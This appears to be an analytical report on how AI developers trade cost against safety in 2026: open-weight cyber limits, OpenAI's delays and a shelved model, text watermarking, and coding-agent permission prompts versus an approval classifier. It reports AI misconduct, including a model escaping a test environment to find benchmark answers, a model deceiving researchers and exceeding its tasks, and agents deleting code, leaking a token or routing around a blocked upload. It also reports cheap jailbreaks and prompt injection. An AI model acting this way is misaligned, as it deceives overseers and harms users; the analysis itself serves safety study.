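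Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). By Moonshot's own figures, the version with its hacking ability intact would have overtaken DeepSeek's model, but the released version did not. An attacker can still download DeepSeek's model, so the change protects potential victims less than the 9.5-point drop suggests.

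Ordinary customers seem to have lost little. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Moonshot reports 65.7% for K3.1 Pro, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. People who wanted the model for defensive security work lost the most. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A model that is worse at exploiting flaws is probably worse at this too.

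Moonshot had several reasons to look responsible. K3 had attracted criticism in August for escaping a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online, and the White House had accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips. A week before the launch, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that look for vulnerabilities. The draft rules can't fully explain why Moonshot removed the data, because it had to do so before or during training, but the company may have expected the rules.

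Choices like Moonshot's also affect how effective other developers' safeguards are. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If that gap holds, a classifier on a closed model keeps a hacking skill from the public for about half a year. After that, an attacker can get it from an open model, unless open-model developers also withhold it.

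### OpenAI's delays and its shelved model

OpenAI mostly sacrificed speed. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that in early August 2026 the company announced it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in its next model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI uses that label for a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The company expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

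According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company paused some frontier model training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. It then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for later versions of Astra until it had set higher safety and security standards for them, and restarted a large one on 28 August.

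Astra launched on 3 September, less than four weeks after OpenAI announced the slowdown. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got the model first and paying customers were to follow within days. It also reports that OpenAI reserved the model's strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers. This restriction resembles Anthropic's division between Fable and Mythos. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the company gave the model new training against jailbreaks, monitors everything it does inside the company, including its written reasoning, and did not let its own staff use it until it had passed an alignment evaluation.

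OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned to launch the model in October, and people expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). In internal tests, the model reportedly failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

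Shelving a trained model costs far more than running a classifier, because the company has paid for the training and gets no sales from it. But OpenAI was well placed to absorb the loss. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, the company had released two other GPT-6 models the week before, and it launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November. That month it also said that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

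The developer shelved the release partly out of self-interest. An agent that deceives its users and exceeds its permissions harms paying customers, who can complain or leave. A model that helps someone build a biological weapon mostly harms people who have never dealt with the company. The decision is therefore good evidence that a leading developer will give up a release over misalignment its customers would notice, but weaker evidence that it would do the same to protect outsiders.

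### Clauses that depend on rivals

Marginal-risk clauses, like the one in OpenAI's safety framework, let a developer relax its safeguards if a rival releases a model without them. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what is already available.

There is a reasonable case for these clauses. If attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, a safeguard burdens customers and prevents little harm, as Anthropic said of the classifier it added before Fable 5's return. Such a clause might also discourage a rival from dropping its safeguards, since the rival would gain less if other developers followed.

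The case is weaker when attackers have to search for a model that will help them. FAR.AI points out that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others, and may give up or attract attention before finding a weak one. Each additional weak model shortens the search. If every developer has a marginal-risk clause, a single careless release can give all of them grounds to relax their safeguards, and each relaxation gives the others a further excuse. Each developer also decides for itself whether the clause's condition has been met, even though it would profit from relaxing.

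The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, addressed these clauses on 17 July 2026 at a meeting with companies that had signed the voluntary code of practice for such models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the office said a company could invoke such a clause only in exceptional circumstances and under "appropriate evidentiary and procedural safeguards". This suggests that a company would have to show evidence about the rival's model and follow a set process, rather than just point to a competitor's launch. The office did not forbid the clauses, and their effect depends heavily on what it will accept as exceptional.

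FAR.AI published its comparison less than two weeks later. OpenAI tightened its requirements in August, even though a rival's frontier model that anyone could jailbreak for $58 would, on a loose reading, have given it grounds to relax them.

### The racing argument

Many people in AI safety take Leike's point further. They expect competition to push the safety tax down to a minimum, so that every developer uses only the safeguards it can't avoid.

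Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives this argument a mathematical form. Two players race to build AI that can do all human intellectual work, and the winner takes nearly everything. If the system turns out to be misaligned, both suffer the same catastrophe, whichever of them deployed it. In a simplified version, let *V* be the prize, *I* the cost of deploying, *p* the probability of catastrophe and *D* the damage to each player. The expected payoffs are:

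deploy first: (1 − p)V − I − pD

let the rival deploy: −pD

The term *pD* appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, and there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that costs each player 5,000. Deploying first is worth −420 and letting the rival deploy is worth −500, so deploying is better by 80. If the damage is ten times as large, the difference is still 80. Tan concludes that a larger shared catastrophe does not deter the race.

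The result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy if the first player waits. If both waited, each would get 0, which is much better than −420. Tan acknowledges that a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In their model, the players choose before the race begins, and mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that once a race is under way, each side assumes the other will accelerate. Tan proposes changing the payoffs, either by making the player who deploys liable for the damage or by having the winner share the prize.

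Today's AI market doesn't look much like Tan's race. Several companies sell competing models, and OpenAI could skip a release and return with another within two months. Tan's argument may better describe a later stage, when one company believes that a single model will decide the race. For now, the more relevant pressure is the ordinary risk of losing customers and time to a competitor.

The table compares what developers outside Anthropic have done under that pressure. A dash marks a row with no reported cost.

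| Developer and model | Safeguard or restriction | Reported cost | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol (tested July 2026) | Layered defences | — | Attacks that FAR.AI did not try |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | New jailbreak training; strongest hacking abilities for trusted testers only; full internal monitoring | Two-week pause in some training; a later launch; about 20% of the compute monitored | Hacking help from the public version if a jailbreak succeeds |
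| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | No release | The planned October launch | — |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro (tested July 2026) | Safeguards that lack some defences its peers use | — | A universal jailbreak for under $300 |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 (tested July 2026) | Safeguards that lack some defences its peers use | — | A universal jailbreak for $58 |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Safeguards that did not stop offensive hacking | — | Weights that nobody can recall |
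| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Hacking data removed from training | 9.5 points on a hacking test | 81% on the same test |
| Meta (September 2026) | A joint commitment to audits and internal controls | — | No legal enforcement |

The releases of Grok, Gemini and Kimi K3 fit the racing argument, because these capable models lacked defences that other companies already used. OpenAI's marginal-risk clause also fits, since it shows the company expected competition to make its requirements hard to keep.

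OpenAI's behaviour in August and September fits the argument much less well. It paused some of its work a few days after Anthropic had insisted that its own measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026), so OpenAI had strong reasons not to fall behind. Moonshot's cuts are another counter-example, though it gave up less. A defender could reply that these companies still did only the minimum, given their customers, regulators and reputations, but the argument doesn't predict much if "minimum" can mean anything from a $58 jailbreak to a shelved model.

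FAR.AI attributes the strongest safeguards to more than a year of steady investment, which OpenAI and Anthropic could afford. A smaller company might have to choose between that work and its next model, so the leaders' behaviour is weak evidence of what a struggling competitor would do. But wealth isn't enough, since Google makes far more profit than either company and its model was much easier to jailbreak. Safeguards also don't have to be expensive to run. Anthropic's newer classifiers add only about 1% to its compute. The obstacle at Google and xAI was more likely the engineering work, the fear of annoying users or the low priority they gave the problem.

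If developers fear losing ground to each other, they should welcome rules that bind them all. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment to independent audits and "robust internal controls" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The commitment leaves the companies to regulate themselves, so a signatory that breaks it risks mainly embarrassment. A firmer agreement between competitors could raise antitrust problems, although Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law gives them more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

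## Text watermarks, withheld for years and then required by law

The European Union requires competing AI developers by law to use one safeguard, the text watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that lets software recognise AI-generated text. It costs almost nothing to run. Google added one to its Gemini chatbot in 2024, but OpenAI left a working version unreleased for years, and Anthropic started only when the law required it.

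### How keyed sampling works

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and software then uses a random number to choose one. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "The weather today was cold and…", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey". With a watermark, the software computes the number from a secret key and the last few words instead of generating it at random. The choice still looks random, but anyone with the key can repeat the computation and check whether the words in a text match the results.

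Google and Anthropic both use versions of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024. It picks each token through a small tournament, as Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, explain. A simplified tournament with one round and two possible words works like this:

1. The model gives "overcast" a probability of 60% and "grey" 40%.
2. The software draws two candidates using these probabilities. It may draw the same word twice.
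3. From the key and the preceding words, it computes a score of 0 or 1 for each word. Both scores are equally likely.
4. The candidate with the higher score wins, and a coin toss settles ties.

The software draws "overcast" twice 36% of the time, "grey" twice 16% of the time and one of each 48% of the time. Over many contexts, the key selects each word in half of the mixed draws. "Overcast" is therefore chosen 36 + 24 = 60% of the time, the same as without a watermark.

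The winning word scores 1 in 62% of cases, compared with 50% in text written without the key. A detector recomputes the scores and averages them over the passage. One sentence is too short to distinguish 62% from 50%. If the detector is allowed to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts, it catches about half of the marked passages with 100 such word choices and about 86% of those with 200.

For two words with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, the general formula is:

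share of winning words that score 1 = 1/2 + p(1 − p)/2

When the model is 99% sure of the next word, the share is only 50.5%, so the watermark leaves almost no signal. This happens very often in computer code, arithmetic and short factual answers. SynthID-Text runs more rounds to strengthen the signal, but extra rounds don't help when every candidate is the same word.

The method needs little extra computation because most of the computation in generating text goes into the probabilities, which the model has to calculate anyway. The tournament then adds a few simple operations. Anthropic says the effect on speed is negligible and the price stays the same, since the watermark produces no extra tokens.

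Google tested whether the watermark affected quality by applying it to part of Gemini's live traffic. Across nearly 20 million responses, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no statistically significant difference. In a separate study, people who compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality. Nemecek and colleagues point out that Google ran the live test itself and published only the totals. Google also used a version of the method that by design leaves the odds of any single answer unchanged, so the test mostly confirms that the software worked as intended.

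### Why OpenAI held back

OpenAI had working prototypes of a text watermark by about 2022. Willison (2024) quotes a Wall Street Journal report on the company's internal documents, which describe two surveys from April 2023. In the first, people worldwide supported a tool for detecting AI text by a margin of four to one. In the second, 69% of ChatGPT users expected such technology to lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% of them said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival did not.

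The surveys asked different people, so they conflict less than they seem to. Detection mostly benefits teachers, editors and readers, and it burdens people who use ChatGPT and would rather hide it. OpenAI gets its revenue from the people who use ChatGPT. The 30% figure is still weak evidence of what users would have done, because the question was hypothetical and "less" could mean one skipped chat or a cancelled subscription.

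When OpenAI confirmed in August 2024 that the tool existed, it gave other reasons for withholding it. According to The Decoder (2024), the company said the detector handled small changes to a text well but was "trivial" to get round by translating the text, having another model rewrite it, or inserting special characters and then deleting them. OpenAI also worried about the effect on non-native English speakers who use ChatGPT to improve their writing.

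On that last worry, a watermark detector would expose students who ask a model to correct their English, which non-native speakers probably do more. But the detector looks for a key, so there is no particular reason for it to flag a student's own plain English. Researchers have found that a different kind of detector, which guesses from style whether a machine wrote a text, wrongly flags non-native writers more often. OpenAI also argued, as Nemecek and colleagues record, that even a low false positive rate would wrongly flag a great many texts at ChatGPT's scale.

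Willison thought competition explained the decision. With several capable chatbots on the market, a determined cheat could use one without a watermark, so watermarking would catch few cheats and put the company that did it at a disadvantage.

### The choice as a two-firm game

Suppose two firms of equal size sell chatbots. If only one marks its text, 30% of its users move a sixth of their use to the other, which takes 5% of its revenue with them. The mark earns the firm no goodwill, because cheats just use the rival. If both firms mark, nobody gains by switching, and each earns goodwill from schools and publishers worth 3% of revenue. The table gives one firm's gain or loss, first without a law and then with a certain fine of 3% of revenue for not marking. (For simplicity, it counts lost revenue as lost profit.)

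| One firm's result (invented figures, % of annual revenue) | Rival marks | Rival doesn't mark |
|---|---|---|
| No law: the firm marks | +3 | −5 |
| No law: the firm doesn't mark | +5 | 0 |
| 3% fine: the firm marks | +3 | −5 |
| 3% fine: the firm doesn't mark | +2 | −3 |

Without a law, the firms face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by not marking its text, whatever its rival does. Both therefore end up with 0, although each would get 3 if both marked.

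With the fine, a firm prefers to mark if its rival does (3 against 2), but still prefers not to if its rival doesn't (−3 against −5). Each firm will therefore mark only if it expects the other to, and a public list of companies that have promised to comply can help create that expectation. The result also depends heavily on how users react. If they moved a third of their use instead of a sixth, 10% of revenue would be at stake, and a firm whose rival marked could gain 7 by refusing and paying the fine.

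The game describes OpenAI better than Google, which watermarked Gemini's text for two years while its biggest rival did not watermark its own. Google probably lost few customers because few of them knew about the watermark. Nemecek and colleagues note that Google's watermark attracted far less public attention than Anthropic's did later. Respondents to OpenAI's survey, by contrast, heard about the watermark before they said what they would do.

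### The European rule

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of generative AI must ensure that its output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated", as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*. The marking must be effective and robust only "as far as this is technically feasible", and minor editing of a person's own text is exempt. Organisations that publish AI output must separately disclose deepfakes and some text on matters of public interest.

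According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), systems already on the EU market had until 2 December to comply, and breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for a large developer is therefore the 3% used in the table, though a regulator could impose less or fine a firm more than once.

A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet the duty, and companies that sign and follow it are presumed to comply. The European Commission counted about 190 signatories by the end of July and 266 by 18 November. Of these, 103 had signed the section on marking, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The November list did not include xAI, Moonshot or DeepSeek. The law also binds companies that haven't signed if they provide AI systems in the EU, but users looking for an unmarked chatbot may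 still find one. They can also download an open-weight model and run it without a watermarking key.

Anthropic chose the broadest coverage, announcing in August that every new Claude model would mark its text for all users worldwide, with no way to turn the watermark off. It said this was because it did not yet have a durable way to limit marking by region. The AI researcher Raschka found this puzzling, since the watermark works while the model is running and needs no retraining. One possible explanation is that text written elsewhere can end up in the EU.

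OpenAI was more selective. On 5 October it said it would watermark eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in the EU over the following weeks, but would not make this a global default, according to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026). API customers in any country can switch the watermark on for some models, but it is off by default. The law probably explains why OpenAI treats API customers differently. The Commission says the duty applies to providers of AI systems, and a company that builds its own chatbot on OpenAI's model may well be one. OpenAI leaves such customers to decide how watermarking fits their own obligations.

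By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed text watermarks for 19 models, including older ones whose grace period had just ended. The watermarks are mandatory for Anthropic's customers everywhere, and they also covered Claude models that customers use through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. On six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a customer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. OpenAI planned to introduce its watermark in the EU well before the deadline, as the default for chat there. It would be optional for anyone who builds on OpenAI's models.

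### The protest over quality

Anthropic's announcement provoked the kind of reaction OpenAI had feared. Nemecek and colleagues cite press reports of users cancelling subscriptions, but these scattered reports can't show whether the total came near the survey's 30%. A tool advertised as removing the watermark collected more than 10,000 endorsements on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

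The technology writer John Gruber wrote that a tool should not sacrifice "an iota of clarity" to embed hidden clues in text. Others worried about the effect on their code. The academics who led the drafting of the code of practice replied that watermarks harm quality only in very short texts. Uuk reports that Kalina Bontcheva, one of the co-chairs, said the drafters had discussed a threshold with major providers and set it at 200 tokens, or about 150 words.

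Nemecek and colleagues tested the complaint on two open-weight models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, using the public version of SynthID-Text. They generated answers to 500 questions with and without the watermark, plus a second unmarked set with different random numbers as a control. The watermark made no more difference than changing the random numbers did. Marked text was no less predictable to a third model than unmarked text, and an AI judge picked the marked answers 50.1% of the time for one model and 51.5% for the other.

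On 364 programming problems, Gemma's programs passed their tests about equally often with and without the watermark, but Llama's pass rate fell from 63.8% to 60.7%, more than chance would readily explain. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark, because there were no choices for the key to affect. Llama's drop gave programmers some grounds for concern, but much of the fear came from research on a different type of watermark, which changes the odds of each word and does more damage to code.

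These tests compare one answer with another, but people often ask for several. Keyvan (2026) notes in *AI text watermarking and quality loss* that Google acknowledged, in the supplement to its own paper, that marked answers to the same prompt resemble each other more than unmarked ones. This happens because the key produces the same scores whenever the same words come before a choice, so the software favours the same word each time. A user who dislikes a sentence and asks for another is therefore more likely to get something similar. A consultant who asked a marked model five times about a trip to a coastal town got four nearly identical openings. Five answers are too few to prove much, but the similarity is what we would expect from the way the method works.

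Watermarking can also affect systems that generate several answers and keep the best, as in Jan Leike's example of a 100% tax. Such a system gains less if the watermark makes the answers more alike, and Google's supplement acknowledges that the system's overall quality could fall. Varying the random numbers between answers reduces the problem. Anthropic's assurance of no practical impact therefore looks right for a single piece of prose but less certain for code and for repeated answers. Nobody outside the company can test it on Claude, because Anthropic has released no matched sets of marked and unmarked text.

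Outsiders also can't check Anthropic's assurance that the watermark identifies no one. SynthID-Text itself carries no information about the user, but a company could give each customer a separate key and trace a text by finding which key matches. The text would look the same to outsiders either way.

The mark could also embarrass businesses. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who used Claude to tidy up or translate their own press releases could leave an AI watermark in them. Anthropic replied that light proofreading changes too few words to leave much of a mark. A translation is fully marked, though, because Claude chooses every word.

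### What a weak mark can do

OpenAI's method, textGrain, addresses the complaint about repetition. In some earlier schemes the key completely determines the next word, so the same prompt can give the same answer every time. OpenAI sets a limit on the key's influence, as Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, describe:

influence of the key on a choice ≤ β × the model's own uncertainty

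The developer picks β, a number between 0 and 1. The rest of the choice stays random even for someone who knows the key, so answers vary more.

The price is a fainter signal. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee consider a text of *n* tokens in which a share n^−p still carries the watermark after people have edited it. The model's typical uncertainty, meaning the chance that the next token isn't its favourite, is n^−q. For long texts, they proved that detection is possible only under these conditions:

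textGrain, basic form: p + q < 1/2

two earlier schemes: p + q/2 < 1/2

Predictable text therefore counts twice as heavily against textGrain as against the earlier schemes. In a 10,000-token text where the model's uncertainty is about 16% (*q* = 0.2), about 6% of the tokens would have to keep the mark for it to be detectable, compared with 2.5% for the earlier schemes. These figures are rough because the theorem describes what happens as texts grow very long. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also built a toy scheme that keeps as much randomness as textGrain and is easier to detect, so OpenAI may be able to preserve that randomness without weakening detection as much.

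In OpenAI's tests on psychology texts, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages and about 95% of 400-token passages, with a target of 1% false positives. It did substantially worse on mathematics. Rijo reports that detection fell to 17% after a quarter of the words were changed. Nemecek and colleagues got lower detection rates for SynthID-Text on ordinary prose, 39% at 200 tokens and 56–59% at 400. Their detector did little better than chance on code. The two groups' tests used different models, texts and detectors, so they don't show which method is better. OpenAI says textGrain matched or beat the alternatives it tried, including SynthID-Text.

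Suppose a school checks 10,000 short essays, of which ChatGPT wrote 2,000. At such rates, the detector would catch 1,600 of the 2,000 if nobody had edited them, and would wrongly flag 80 of the 8,000 that students wrote themselves. If the students who used ChatGPT first changed a quarter of the words, it would catch 340, and the 80 wrongly flagged essays would then make up almost a fifth of all those flagged.

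OpenAI says it keeps its detector off the public web because of missed watermarks and false positives. Only approved researchers and expert organisations can apply to use it. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and educational organisations, and for some businesses that need it for compliance. The public had favoured a detection tool by four to one, but still has no tool of its own to check the marked text it now receives. Each company's detector recognises only that company's key, and there is no shared way to check a text for every company's watermark.

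The mandate brought text watermarking into use after competition had kept it out. Watermarking's near-zero running cost had not persuaded OpenAI to adopt it, and the company's objections about evasion and false accusations were still valid when it complied. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* still calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. The law changed the penalty for leaving text unmarked and gave OpenAI reason to expect that its main rivals would mark their text too.

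Even a weak watermark is useful when nobody is trying to evade detection. Researchers who know a detector's error rates can estimate how much of a large collection of unedited text came from one developer's models, even if they can't be sure about any single document. The watermark is much less useful against students who cheat or people who spread disinformation, because they have a reason to rewrite the text or use another model.

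A company can meet the formal duty with a mark that rarely survives editing, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it could have done better. Nemecek and colleagues therefore want developers to publish their detectors' error rates and their watermarks' settings, and to let independent auditors examine how they handle keys. The Commission could partly achieve this without a new law, because Article 50 lets it impose common rules on marking and detection if the voluntary code proves inadequate.

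## Permission prompts in coding agents

No law requires a coding agent to ask permission before it acts. Anthropic made permission prompts the default from the start in Claude Code, its tool for writing and running software. Users could switch the prompts off, and by mid-2026 many had. Users approved 97% of the prompts they still saw. In August Anthropic replaced the prompts with a classifier as the default for individuals and small teams, citing a study in which paid testers approved a dangerous command about six times in seven.

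### Why an agent asks

A chatbot's bad answer does nothing until someone acts on it, but a coding agent can do damage directly because it runs commands on the user's computer, often with access to the company's servers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might do damage. It may be overeager and solve a problem in a way the user would never have allowed. It may make an honest mistake, such as taking a shared server for a test machine. An attacker may have planted instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads (prompt injection). Or the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own.

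Anthropic's internal log includes several examples of overeager agents. One misread an instruction and deleted branches of code on a remote server, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a live database.

When Claude Code launched, it could read files freely but needed approval to change a file, run a command or use the network, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. Anthropic thought this was workable because most users were developers, who can read a command and see what it will do.

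Permission prompts use almost no computing power, so nearly all of the burden falls on the user. A developer can't start a large task and walk away, because the agent stops at the first prompt and waits. Anthropic says the prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. If reading each prompt carefully took 20 seconds, 100 prompts would take over half an hour and also interrupt the developer's other work.

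### How users responded

People who approve one harmless request after another tend to stop reading them. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue and noticed it within weeks of the launch. In its earlier data, users approved about 93% of prompts. By August 2026 they approved 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97% of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of all commands. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but people often reject a plan because they want something built differently, so the comparison with command approvals is weak.

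The settings are better evidence because they show people choosing not to review what the agent does. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands automatically, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules were broad. A rule that lets the agent run any Python program lets it do almost anything. Bypass mode turns off nearly all prompts, and 62% of users had either used it or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

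"Don't ask again" may cover only one harmless command, which makes the 62% less alarming. Some of the bypass sessions presumably ran in isolated containers, where Anthropic considers the mode acceptable. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent mid-task more often.

Even careful programmers seem to check the agent's code more closely than its actions. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) cites a survey of 203 coding agent users. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one kind of action without a close look.

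This fits poorly with the view that adoption depends on who bears the loss. A coding agent that deletes files usually harms the user or the user's employer, yet users still gave up permission prompts because the prompts interrupted them every few minutes and the harm might never happen.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox limits what the agent's commands can reach, so the user doesn't have to approve each one. Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code in October 2025. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that the sandbox must let the agent change files only in its working folder and connect only to approved servers. A hijacked agent could send out any secret it can read if the network weren't restricted, or tamper with the system and escape the sandbox if file changes weren't.

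The sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. It also works even when no one recognises a command as dangerous, but it can't prevent harm inside its limits, such as the loss of the project's own files.

The sandbox's drawback is maintenance, because users have to configure each new capability and loosen the restrictions for any task that needs the network or the rest of the machine. On Linux, Anthropic asks users to install two extra packages first. The sandbox was also optional, and in late September 2026 Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* still explained how users could switch it on themselves.

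Stronger isolation has greater drawbacks. Anthropic's agent for office work, Claude Cowork, first ran inside a complete virtual machine (a simulated computer) because its users can't be expected to judge shell commands. If the virtual machine failed to start, the product was unusable, so Anthropic moved the agent outside and used the virtual machine only for the code that the agent runs. Corporate security teams also complained that their software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine.

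### A classifier in place of the user

In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second model, a classifier, approves or blocks actions by its coding agent, Claude Code. Claude Code allows some actions without any check, including reading files and editing files in the project folder, where the developer can review and undo changes. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier.

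As in Anthropic's classifiers against weapons, a quick first stage screens everything and a slower second stage examines what the first one flags. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages, so the agent's arguments and an attacker's planted text can't persuade it to approve a command. A separate probe scans incoming material for planted instructions and warns the agent about them.

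When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for another way. A false positive usually leads to one retry, which the user may never notice, so it is much less disruptive than a wrongly refused question in a chatbot. In one case at Anthropic, an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked the attempt, and Claude asked the user what to do. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action.

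Anthropic tested the first version on three sets of actions:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked (10,000 real actions by staff's agents) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to send data out missed (1,000 synthetic cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed most of the false positives but more than doubled the misses. Anthropic accepted that trade to keep the agent working. The 17% miss rate is also imprecise because it is based on about nine misses in 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

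In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, if a user asked Claude to clean up a pull request (a proposed change to shared code), the classifier could wrongly treat that request as permission to overwrite the shared history.

Anthropic wrote that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping all checks, but "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approved every action themselves. The case for making it the default therefore depended on how many people actually reviewed actions carefully.

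### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic tried to answer that with an experiment, which it published in August 2026. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study, in an environment built for the experiment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode.

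The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and auto mode caught 89%. Anthropic also published how often each caught what the other missed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both a person and the classifier to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. Adding the person would have increased protection by about half a percentage point, but the agent would have had to wait for that person's answer on every command.

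The testers also rejected a smaller share of dangerous commands later in a session, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the natural explanation, but people who approve everything quickly may get through more prompts, so part of the decline could be due to a higher share of careless people in the late group.

This is strong evidence that people click through prompts, but 13.6% isn't a reliable estimate of how often working developers catch dangerous commands. Anthropic paid for the study and sells the product that performed best. The testers' own files weren't at risk, so they were probably less careful than someone working on a live database. However, every session included a dangerous command, which is far more often than most developers see one. People are worse at spotting rare events, so working developers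 might catch a smaller share. It's hard to say which effect is larger.

The study also doesn't report how many harmless commands either side rejected. Auto mode probably rejected few, given the 0.4% rate in the March test, but a fair comparison would measure both kinds of error on the same tasks.

An online game gives some idea of how well people spot threats when they're paying attention. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) describes the game, in which players had to approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the players knew they were looking for them. Over more than 40,000 runs, the average player still missed one threat in three. Players missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the machine. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only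 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

The game and the study used different people and commands, so the gap between catching two thirds and catching a seventh is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that most developers can recognise a dangerous command when they look at it. If so, asking far fewer questions would help more than wording the prompts better.

### Real sessions and outside tests

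Anthropic also analysed real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

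These figures come from actual work, unlike the tester study's, but they are hard to interpret. They cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show the rate of harm across all use. If the safety systems flag more trivial incidents in auto mode, its share of serious ones will look smaller. Auto mode was also optional at the time, so its users may have differed in their tasks or their caution. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the number of sessions or any figure for bypass mode, although a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

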